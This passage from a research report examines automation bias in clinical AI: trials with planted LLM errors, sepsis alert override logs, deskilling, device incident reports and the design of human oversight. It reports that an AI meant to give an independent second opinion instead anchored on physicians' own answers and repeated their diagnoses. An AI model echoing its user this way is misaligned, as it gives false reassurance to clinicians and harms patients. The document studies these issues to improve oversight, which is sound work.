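An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared American physicians with and without an LLM. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. If the physicians in Pakistan would also have scored about 74% alone, those given three wrong recommendations did about as well overall as they would have without AI, because the correct advice made up for the errors. If they would have scored 84% alone, the errors lowered their scores and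 the correct advice did almost nothing to offset this. The American figure isn't enough to determine which is true, because the trials used different doctors in different countries.

### Would a wrong colleague do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that the drop in accuracy in the trial by Qazi and colleagues may be the ordinary effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who reads a consultant's mistaken note will also make more mistakes, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show automation bias. It is sensible to follow a source that is usually right in doubtful cases, though this will sometimes lead to an error.

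A fairly simple trial could test the objection. One group of physicians would diagnose cases without advice. A second would get wrong recommendations labelled as coming from an LLM, and a third would get the same text labelled as coming from a senior colleague. If accuracy were equally reduced in both groups with advice, the physicians would be responding to wrong information regardless of its source. If accuracy fell further with the LLM label, the label itself would be having an effect. A fourth group could read the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's usual clipped style, which would show whether fluent writing makes the error harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this possibility a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly.

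This trial would have to be much larger than the one in Pakistan. That team planned for 25 physicians per group to detect a difference of 8 points. A similar trial would need about 100 per group to detect a difference of 4 points between the AI and the colleague.

Even if the objection is correct, the errors still reach patients. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* found that physicians failed to filter out inaccurate advice. It also observed that nobody can regulate what doctors tell each other, but designers can change an AI system. Software can also repeat the same mistake at every hospital that installs it, whereas a mistaken consultant misleads only the colleagues who ask for advice.

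### Doctors who kept believing the label

Clinicians in the experiments above did not see patient outcomes, which might have exposed the errors. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports on 223 physicians across two online experiments that did show outcomes. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

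The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct answers were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" |
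|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Drug works: average rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Drug useless: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Drug useless: average rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, differences in treatment made the false labels look partly correct. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover and only about 14 of the others. The second group would recover less often because fewer of them got the drug, but a physician who noticed the gap might think the AI was right. To discover the error, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group.

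That explanation does not work for the second experiment, where about 21 patients in each group would recover and the physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones. They left only about six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated, which is a small sample, but the 19 or so untreated "low sensitivity" patients should have been enough to raise doubts. Physicians who treated more "low sensitivity" patients also rated the drug as more effective for them, so giving the drug and watching most patients recover seems to have strengthened the false belief.

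Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been behaving sensibly. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody had told them how well the AI had been tested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. An earlier version of the experiment, which used ordinary internet users and did not explicitly mention AI, produced the same pattern. People apparently trusted the labels even when they did not know an AI had supplied them, which gives some support to the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable were no more likely than others to let the labels guide treatment.

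### Triage and allocation

The experiment by Vinas and colleagues is closer to resource allocation than the diagnostic experiments are, because physicians used an AI ranking to choose who got a treatment. When the drug worked, the wrong labels led them to withhold it from patients who would have benefited. But the drug was free and unlimited, so a physician could have treated everyone, which is not possible with intensive care beds.

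None of the wrong-advice experiments described here involved triage nurses or bed managers. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) asked 50 physicians about triage, risk and treatment for an actor playing a patient with chest pain, then let them revise their answers after reading advice from GPT-4. The study tested whether the advice improved their decisions, and no errors were planted in it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* asked doctors whether they would order a chest CT, a limited resource, before and after they saw AI markings on an X-ray, but it did not aim to mislead them either.

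The results for diagnosis may not carry over to triage. A radiologist can examine the area the software outlined, but a nurse who sees "level 4" beside a patient with chest pain has to judge how dangerous waiting would be. A level that understates urgency works like a missing flag, the type of error that even experienced mammogram readers handled badly. Researchers could test this by showing triage nurses recorded visits, making the suggested level one step less urgent for a few seriously ill patients, and comparing the nurses' rate of under-triage with that of nurses who saw no suggestion. For bed managers, the equivalent error would be a forecast of four admissions on an evening when seven patients needed beds.

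### What written cases leave out

Clinicians in these experiments could not examine the patient, repeat a blood test or come back an hour later. In a hospital they can, and a nurse may say that the patient looks worse than the score suggests, or a pharmacist may question a prescription. Each of these is a chance to catch an error, so clinicians probably accept wrong advice less often at work than they do in written cases. They may also take more care when a real patient could die.

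Other omissions may make the experiments understate how often clinicians follow wrong advice. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and, as far as the trial's design shows, no other patients to look after. A doctor in a crowded emergency department has interruptions, tired colleagues and less time to check a recommendation. Researchers are trying to make the tests more realistic. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received AI suggestions during a live simulated consultation, while they were still gathering information. The team notes that most earlier randomised studies used fixed text cases or structured tasks. Others have tried to reduce the bias itself, for example by testing behavioural nudges in a trial with 72 physicians.

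Evidence from ordinary practice is somewhat more reassuring. In LungIMPACT, readers and the AI disagreed on 30% of chest X-rays, so those readers were not simply copying its findings. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians without it. An automatic classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. However, such a comparison would not detect a physician who accepted one wrong suggestion in fifty.

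The error rate is the least realistic feature of the experiments. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their test, and Qazi and colleagues altered half of the cases in one group. An unrealistically high error rate can make a helpful tool look harmful. In an invented example, doctors recognise 70% of septic patients without an alert system, 90% of those it flags, and 40% of those it fails to flag. They would recognise 85% of septic patients overall with a system that misses 10% of them, but 65% with one that misses half.

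| Out of 100 septic patients | Flagged | Not flagged | Recognised without alerts | Recognised with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hospital | 80 | 20 | 70 | 80 |
| In an experiment | 50 | 50 | 70 | 65 |

The doctors behave identically in both rows, but the system helps in the hospital and does harm in the experiment. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that measures of trust and reliance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

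However, doctors may check the software less if it is nearly always right, and so find even fewer of the patients it misses. If they found none of the 20 patients without a flag in the hospital row, they would still recognise 72 patients, slightly more than with no alerts. But they would have recognised 14 of those 20 without the software, so a hospital that counted only the total would record an improvement even though those 14 patients lost care they would otherwise have had.

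## Alert logs, interviews and incident reports from working hospitals

In the experiments, researchers set the error rate and clinicians had few other tasks. In a working hospital, the record system can log what staff do with each alert, including whether they open it, which button they press and what they order next. Interviews can help explain why staff respond as they do, and incident reports describe some of the cases that went wrong.

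### What counts as answering an alert

Staff response rates to sepsis alerts vary widely. TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. They did so within an hour for 53% of alerts and within three hours for 73%. At another large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

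Staff may acknowledge alerts that are of little use to them. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* describes a maternity unit where nurses acknowledged all but 13 of 2,643 simple rule-based alerts. They chose "MD aware, ongoing treatment" for 52% of the alerts, so they probably learned nothing new from those. They chose "will notify MD" for 28%.

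*Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed breakdown from 14 hospitals of Ochsner Health, a Louisiana-based system that used Epic's sepsis model. When the model rated a ward patient as high risk, the nurse answered three questions about possible infection, typical signs of sepsis and new organ problems. Nurses began 1,959 of these screenings between March and September 2022 and answered yes to all three for 237 patients.

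| What happened after three yes answers | Patients |
|---|---|
| Nurse recorded that the patient was already receiving appropriate care | 182 |
| Staff started the sepsis protocol | 39 |
| Nurse did not complete the screening | 6 |
| End-of-life care, a doctor's direction or another reason | 7 |
| Nurse did not submit the answers | 3 |

Staff started the protocol for only 39 of the 237 patients (16%), but 182 of the others were already receiving care. Excluding those 182, the rate was 71% (39 of 55). This figure relies on the nurses' own entries, and some nurses may have chosen "already receiving appropriate management" because it was an easy way to close an alert.

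Fixler and colleagues compare the 16% response rate with action rates of 8% to 12% for all of Ochsner's alerts and conclude that the sepsis tools did better. But the 16% excludes every screening in which a nurse answered no to a question. The 39 protocols are 2% of all 1,959 screenings. The response rate in this log is therefore 2%, 16% or 71%, depending on which patients we count.

### Why an override can be right

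An override rate alone can't show whether staff are overseeing the software well. In a hypothetical example, three wards each get 100 sepsis alerts, of which 20 are correct.

| | Correct alerts overridden (of 20) | False alerts overridden (of 80) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A examines every patient and judges correctly | 0 | 80 | 80% |
| Ward B dismisses four in five without looking | 16 | 64 | 80% |
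| Ward C accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Wards A and B have the same override rate, but staff in ward B ignore 16 septic patients. Ward C has the lowest override rate, and its staff treat 80 patients for a disease they don't have. To find these differences, someone has to examine the records of a sample of patients, including some whose alerts staff accepted.

The 13% figure for Epic's alerts has the same problem. At Michigan, about one in eight alerts from the model's first version was correct, so staff who accepted 13% of alerts could in principle have accepted exactly the right ones. But staff can acknowledge an alert without agreeing with it, and they can't know which alerts are correct without reading them all.

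High override rates are also common for prescribing alerts, which mostly use fixed rules instead of AI. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites a study in which staff overrode 86.3% of drug allergy alerts. They often did so because the earlier reaction was not life-threatening or the allergy was only a probable match, so many of those overrides were presumably correct.

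### How volume and accuracy change the response

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as they become more frequent or less useful. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study by Slight and colleagues in NHS hospitals. Nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported a greater loss of vigilance than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study can't show that the number of alerts was the cause, because nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time.

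The number of alerts can rise sharply when the mix of patients changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, or from about one for every 11 patients to one for every five.

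Even before the pandemic, these hospitals each had about 40 alerts per day, whereas TREWS produced about nine per hospital. The lower volume may help explain why staff answered so many TREWS alerts, although the hospitals may also have differed in size. Doctors confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, so opening one was fairly likely to be worth their time. After feedback from clinicians, the version at one hospital raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. This can reduce false alarms, but it also gives staff less warning.

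At Ochsner, staff received fewer alerts per inpatient day as the study went on, and the share they acted on rose from 8.7% to 12.2%. This is consistent with staff paying more attention to each alert when they receive fewer, but more hospitals joined during the study and the team kept improving the alerts, so the fall in volume may not be the reason the share rose.

Removing unhelpful alerts doesn't always leave mostly useful ones. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre that had 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system and cut the volume by 75%, which would leave 12 alerts per admission. If the redesign only removed alerts and added none, at most four of those 12 would be clinically significant.

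Nurses also receive alarms from patient monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies and mainly positive effects in 14. In some studies, staff exhausted by earlier experience with alarms avoided them or switched them off, and counts of overrides do not include alarms that have been switched off.

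### What it costs to disagree

Sometimes clinicians have good reason to doubt the software but find it easier to go along with it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) gives the example of a thyroid scan in which the doctor thinks a lump is a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as probably cancer. If she overrides the flag, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may face a legal claim if the AI turns out to be right. If she accepts it, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy, but that is much less likely to be held against her.

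At Ochsner, dismissing a sepsis alert took less effort than accepting it. A doctor could dismiss an alert by choosing a reason from a short list, while accepting it started a protocol and a timer that the whole team could see. Two of the reasons, that the patient did not have sepsis or was already receiving adequate treatment, also silenced the alert for 24 hours. Tired doctors would therefore be more likely to dismiss an alert at Ochsner, but to accept the flag in the thyroid example.

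Time pressure also affects what staff read. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another reason. One explained that updating a resuscitation plan was not a priority at that moment. Some felt little fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts, so low fatigue in a staff survey could be a bad sign. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many trainee doctors also find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

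The review *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* found that hospital leaders have asked for early warning software, while some of the staff who use it complain of false alarms and opaque algorithms. Nurses and doctors in the review saw machine-learning systems as support and considered themselves responsible for the final decision. They valued the predictions most when a patient's data were hard to interpret or the alert came with a specific action.

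There is less evidence about hierarchy. The Ochsner protocol let nurses order a lactate test without first persuading a doctor. In a hospital without such a rule, a nurse who agrees with an alert may have to challenge a doctor who has already dismissed it. Some emergency physicians surveyed by Shy and colleagues did not know whether their own department used AI, so they were not in a position to disagree with it.

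Some executives who decide which tools their hospitals install doubt that staff can provide this safeguard. Their remarks come from one conference panel, covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine says "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and adds that there are too few humans anyway. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care says physicians increasingly trust AI and won't check every summary it writes. Jefferson Health used AI to search a year of MRI scans for neurological conditions, and its team was too small to handle all the patients the software flagged.

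### Losing the skill to work without AI

Clinicians can correct the software only if they can still do the task themselves. The best-known evidence that AI might erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the team looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

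A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since examined the same question over a longer period. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after they lost it. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means unaided detection fell.

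| Doctors | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection after AI | Adjusted or modelled odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The Polish study had no control group, so the season or a change in patients could explain some of the fall. AI was also available during the second period, and if doctors tended to use it for patients more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find.

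The Norwegian trial is limited because it counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of confirmed adenomas, and because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Its results do not rule out a smaller loss of skill among experienced doctors. The two confidence intervals for experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, which at the Norwegian starting rate would mean a fall of about two to five percentage points. The Polish doctors also still had AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had lost it altogether and may have concentrated harder.

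Training with AI may help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with the software later did better on quality measures when working alone. They compared only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain the result.

None of these studies involved triage or bed management. If software suggests a triage level for every patient who arrives, nurses never assess anyone without it, so a hospital would have to switch it off occasionally to find out whether their unaided judgement had changed.

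### Stanford's vaccine formula

The clearest documented failure in allocation involved a formula that used no machine learning. Stanford Medicine used it in December 2020 to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. It selected only seven of the hospital's roughly 1,300 residents (doctors in training), according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). That same week, the hospital had asked residents to volunteer for intensive care shifts.

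STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020) describes Stanford's vaccine distribution tool as a rules-based formula that took into account age, job and public health guidance. Residents rotate between departments, so they had no assigned "location" and scored zero points for it, according to an email quoted in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). They also got fewer points because they were young.

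In a simplified version with invented points, staff get one point per decade of age and up to five for the infection risk where they work. A 30-year-old resident in a COVID ward should get 3 + 5 = 8 points, but if her location is missing, she gets no points for risk and scores 3. A 60-year-old professor assigned to a low-risk clinic gets 6 + 1 = 7, even if he has worked from home since March.

In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), Stanford residents wrote that, as they understood it, someone had identified the error in the vaccine plan on Tuesday and leaders had decided not to revise the plan before its release on Friday. Palo Alto Online reported that the vaccine task force allegedly left the list unchanged when residents contacted it. Stanford's leaders apologised after a protest that Friday. The hospital then dropped the formula and gave more doses to frontline residents, according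 to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*.

This account comes mainly from the residents, and it doesn't establish automation bias. If they were right about Tuesday, at least one person knew the output was wrong and failed to act on it. If they were mistaken, the reviewers may have trusted the list. Either way, anyone could have checked the formula by hand, and counting the residents on the list would have exposed the problem. The people most likely to notice who was missing were the residents, senior doctors and department chairs. Angela Primbas, a resident, told The Stanford Daily that none of these groups had a part in the decision.

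### Injuries and malfunctions in the device database

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA, whose public database is called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices that use AI. Two products that do not rank patients, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter, account for 594 of them. The database classes two of the 943 events as deaths, but the family had not blamed the device in either case.

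Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a 2026 investigation, counted at least 1,401 incident reports from 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of them mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Two patients who had strokes after operations in 2022 and 2023 have sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries.

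The table sets out four cases from these two sources.

| Device | What the system produced | What staff or patients had to go on | What followed | Evidence of automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartFlow analysis of a patient's heart, 2019 | A false negative | A negative result | Serious chest pain, then an urgent procedure | Not shown. The company blamed an analyst's mistake |
| WAVE, for monitoring patients remotely | Emergency alerts that did not reach the right people | No alert | No severe harm in either of two reports | Not shown |
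| Medtronic implanted heart monitors | Allegedly no flag for abnormal rhythms, in 16 reports | Disputed. Medtronic blames data display for some cases | No reported injuries | Not shown. Medtronic accepts one missed event |
| TruDi | Allegedly the wrong position for surgical instruments | The position given by the system | At least 10 reported injuries | Inferred from claims that it misled surgeons |

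The owner of TruDi says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The FDA received eight reports about the device in the roughly three years before the company added AI, and it has received at least 100 since. We can't tell whether the risk per operation rose without knowing how many operations used the system in each period.

To show automation bias in any of these cases, investigators would need evidence that the clinician had reason to doubt the output and followed it anyway. A surgeon who relies on a navigation system where he can't see may be using it as intended.

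### Why incident reports undercount

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of the AI devices it examined, but the others are not necessarily safe. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* explains that staff often fail to connect an injury with a device, don't know how to report it or work in places where people seldom report anything. Many emergency department risk scores are also built locally and unregulated, as Toro-Tobon notes, so their errors may never reach a device database.

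Faulty predictions are also hard to detect from individual incident reports. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease that he turns out not to have, that doesn't show the model malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be free of it. Babic and colleagues point out that the fault shows up only across a group, for example when 100 patients all score 80% but only 30 have the disease. MAUDE, however, collects reports one event at a time. Babic and colleagues also describe a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. The doctors have no injury to report, so the regulator never learns that the tool doesn't work.

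The patients a system fails to flag are the hardest to find, because they don't appear in its alert log. At Michigan, researchers found the septic patients that the Epic model had missed only because they also checked patients without alerts.

Even a careful investigation may not reveal the software's part in a delay. Suppose a ward patient's risk score stays just below the threshold overnight, and a nurse visits three other patients whose names the software has marked in red. By morning the first patient is in septic shock. Her record contains her vital signs and the time of her antibiotics, but unless the hospital stores what was on the screen, the investigator can't see which names were red at 3 a.m. and will probably attribute the delay to late recognition by the nurse.

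Stanford's error came to light within days because it harmed doctors, who could compare notes and protest outside the hospital. Patients whom software moves down a reading list can't respond in the same way because they don't know the list exists.

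## How human oversight is designed into the work and required by law

When software moves a patient down a list, the patient depends on staff to notice. Whether they do depends partly on their skill and attention, and partly on how the hospital and the software's designers have arranged the work. Those arrangements determine what staff see, when they see it, how long they have to judge it, and what happens if nobody objects.

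### Four working designs

TriageGO, MARS-ED and MASAI each divided the work between people and software differently. In a fourth design, people look at only some of the cases.

| Design | What the person sees, and when | Time to judge it | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice the nurse may reject (TriageGO) | A suggested level and a short explanation, seconds after she enters the patient's details | The rest of the triage assessment | The patient has no triage level |
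| First judgement, then the score (MARS-ED) | The score, after the doctor has assessed the patient and recorded an opinion | A short pause, while a researcher asks about changes | The doctor's plan stands |
| AI sets the number of readers (MASAI) | The mammogram with the software's marks | A normal reading | A low-scoring mammogram gets one reader instead of two |
| Software clears the case | Nothing | None | The patient gets a normal result |

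A nurse who uses TriageGO has to enter a triage level whether or not she agrees with the software, so disagreeing takes few extra steps. If the software instead filled in its own level and nurses only had to press a key to confirm it, busy nurses would probably accept more of its suggestions, both good and bad.

The hospital can later check which was right when a doctor's judgement differed from the score only if the doctor recorded that judgement before seeing the score. But the advice may then come too late to be useful, as it perhaps did in Maastricht, where doctors changed one plan in 644.

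In the MASAI design, the score and a threshold, rather than a radiologist, determine whether a particular mammogram needs only one reader. The people who set the threshold and count the cancers that appear between screening rounds oversee this decision. The count was acceptable in the trial, but a clinic that copied the design without counting these cancers would have no real check on the decision to use one reader.

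IDx-DR, the program for diabetic eye disease, already returns results without a specialist's reading, and a hospital could in principle let software clear normal chest X-rays in the same way. The software's mistakes would be hard to find, however. Suppose a program clears 50,000 X-rays a year and misses a serious disease in 20 of them. A radiologist who rereads a random sample of 1,000 will find 0.4 of the missed cases on average, and has a 67% chance of finding none. The hospital would learn more by checking which cleared patients were later diagnosed with lung cancer, although that might take a year or two.

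### Knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene

Having a clinician in the process does not by itself provide oversight, according to a 2026 commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen in *npj Digital Medicine*. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four conditions: the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene.

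Staff need to know when a model's scores are unreliable. Epic advises hospitals using its second sepsis model not to rely on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. A nurse who doesn't know this may be reassured by a low score at 20 minutes.

Time is the easiest condition to check, because it takes only multiplication. If software raises 200 flags a day and each takes three minutes to review, the hospital needs ten staff hours a day. If it has only four, staff can spend 72 seconds on each flag, or spend the full three minutes on 80 and leave 120 unreviewed. Flags may have to wait even when there are enough staff hours. If all 200 arrived during one reviewer's 12-hour shift, she would be busy 83% of the time, and the queueing formula for a radiologist's list gives an average wait of about 15 minutes before she opened each flag.

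Raising the alert threshold can reduce alerts to a number staff have time to review, but it lowers sensitivity somewhat. At Kaiser's rate of about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, a hospital with 700 patients would have about 20 alerts a day, which would take an hour to review at three minutes each.

Staff can have the authority to intervene without being able to do so. A nurse at Ochsner, for example, has the authority to order a lactate test but can't get one done if the laboratory is closed. A bed manager may be entitled to reject a proposed transfer but see it only after the porter has moved the patient.

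These conditions come from an argument rather than a trial, and meeting them may not be enough. The physicians in the experiment by Qazi and colleagues had training and time and were completely free to reject the advice, yet they did much worse when it contained errors. Their training covered LLMs in general, so it may not have taught them where this system was likely to fail. But a hospital that met all four conditions would still need a way to find the errors its staff had missed.

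### Controls that don't depend on one reviewer

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to build the four conditions into every stage of a system's life, from purchase to retirement, rather than rely on individual vigilance for oversight. For prediction software, the first such control is a local test, because hospitals can need very different thresholds for the same software, as they did with the second Epic model. Before nurses have to respond to any alerts, a hospital could run the software in silent mode for a few months to see how many to expect.

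Monitoring after launch works best with a rule, written in advance, for when to act. Suppose 30% of a hospital's alerts are normally correct, and a senior nurse checks a random 50 each week. She expects about 15 correct alerts, but the number will vary by chance, so the hospital decides to act only if she finds seven or fewer.

| True share of correct alerts | Chance of seven or fewer in one week | Chance of this at least once in four weeks |
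|---|---|---|
| 30% (normal) | 0.7% | 3% |
| 15% (the model has deteriorated) | 52% | 95% |

The rule would usually detect a serious deterioration within a month, but in a hospital where nothing was wrong, it would have about a one-in-three chance of giving a false alarm over a year. It would therefore make sense to investigate after one bad week and switch the alerts off after two in a row. The number of alerts also needs a limit. For example, anyone counting sepsis alerts could have seen them surge at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic without knowing which ones were correct.

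The nurse's sample leaves out patients who never had an alert, so the hospital would also have to look back at the scores of patients who turned out to have sepsis.

A named person also has to be responsible for deciding when to switch a system off, especially where several parties share responsibility for checking it. If the residents' account of Stanford's vaccine list is right, someone in that role with the power to stop the release might have prevented the failure. That person would need a deputy for nights and holidays, and a plan for how staff will work while the software is off.

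### Who should go first

Showing the AI's advice first may bias the clinician. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. Deferring to an AI helps when it is right but does harm otherwise, so the best time to show its advice depends on how good the advice is.

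*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared giving physicians an AI's opinion before and after they answered. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases. The researchers had instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. The AI gave its opinion first for 27 physicians. The other 43 answered using only conventional resources and then consulted the AI, so their first answers also served as the comparison without AI.

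| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | Not compared |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of physician first to 7.6 in favour of AI first). The trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

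This does not show that AI should go first in a hospital. The advice contained no planted errors, and the AI working alone scored about 87%, so physicians who deferred to it usually gained. If the advice had often been wrong, the AI-first group could have fallen behind. The physician-first group provides some evidence on harm, since their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI.

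The trial also revealed a problem with the physician-first order that designers could easily overlook. Physicians in that group gave the AI their own answers along with the case, and the AI apparently anchored on them. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Some of the overlap may reflect good diagnoses that any system would list, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason.

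A doctor becomes more confident when a second opinion matches hers, even if it only repeats her own answer. Software can prevent a model from copying her judgement by storing it where the model can't read it until the model has finished. A score such as RISKINDEX doesn't have this problem because it never receives the doctor's opinion.

Staff may also skip the first step. Six of the 43 physicians in the physician-first group did not always follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answer, even though they had volunteered for the trial. In an emergency department, the extra time would give staff another reason to skip it. Writing down a first judgement added 57 seconds in this trial compared with the other order. At that rate, 300 patients a day would take nearly five more hours of staff time. Triage decisions are simpler than these cases, so the added time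 might be much smaller. A hospital could also ask for a first judgement only where an error would be most dangerous.

### Accuracy reminders and coloured lights

Instead of changing the order, designers can tell clinicians how far to trust each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint by the team that ran the experiment in Pakistan, tested this. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

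Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two signals. The first was a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, so that they would not expect it to be perfect. The second was a traffic light and a number showing a rating for the recommendation in each case, which was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different model families.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If they gained nothing on the three correct recommendations, they gained about 15 points on the three wrong ones. In the team's earlier experiment, errors lowered scores by an average of 14 points over six cases, so the signals may recover roughly half the loss. This comparison is loose because the two experiments used different versions of ChatGPT and different groups of physicians.

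The traffic light may work less well outside the experiment. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's text, so three other LLMs had a good chance of recognising them as wrong. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because a rare disease is missing from the medical texts used to train most LLMs, the other three may make the same mistake. The light would then be green beside a wrong answer and could reassure whoever reads it, as low scores may have reassured the mammogram readers studied by Taib and colleagues.

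The trial tested both signals together, so it can't show whether the general reminder contributed anything. Knowing this would be useful because a reminder costs almost nothing, whereas a hospital would have to run and maintain three extra models for the traffic light. A further trial could use errors the system made by itself and count how often the light was green for them.

### Is human review mostly symbolic?

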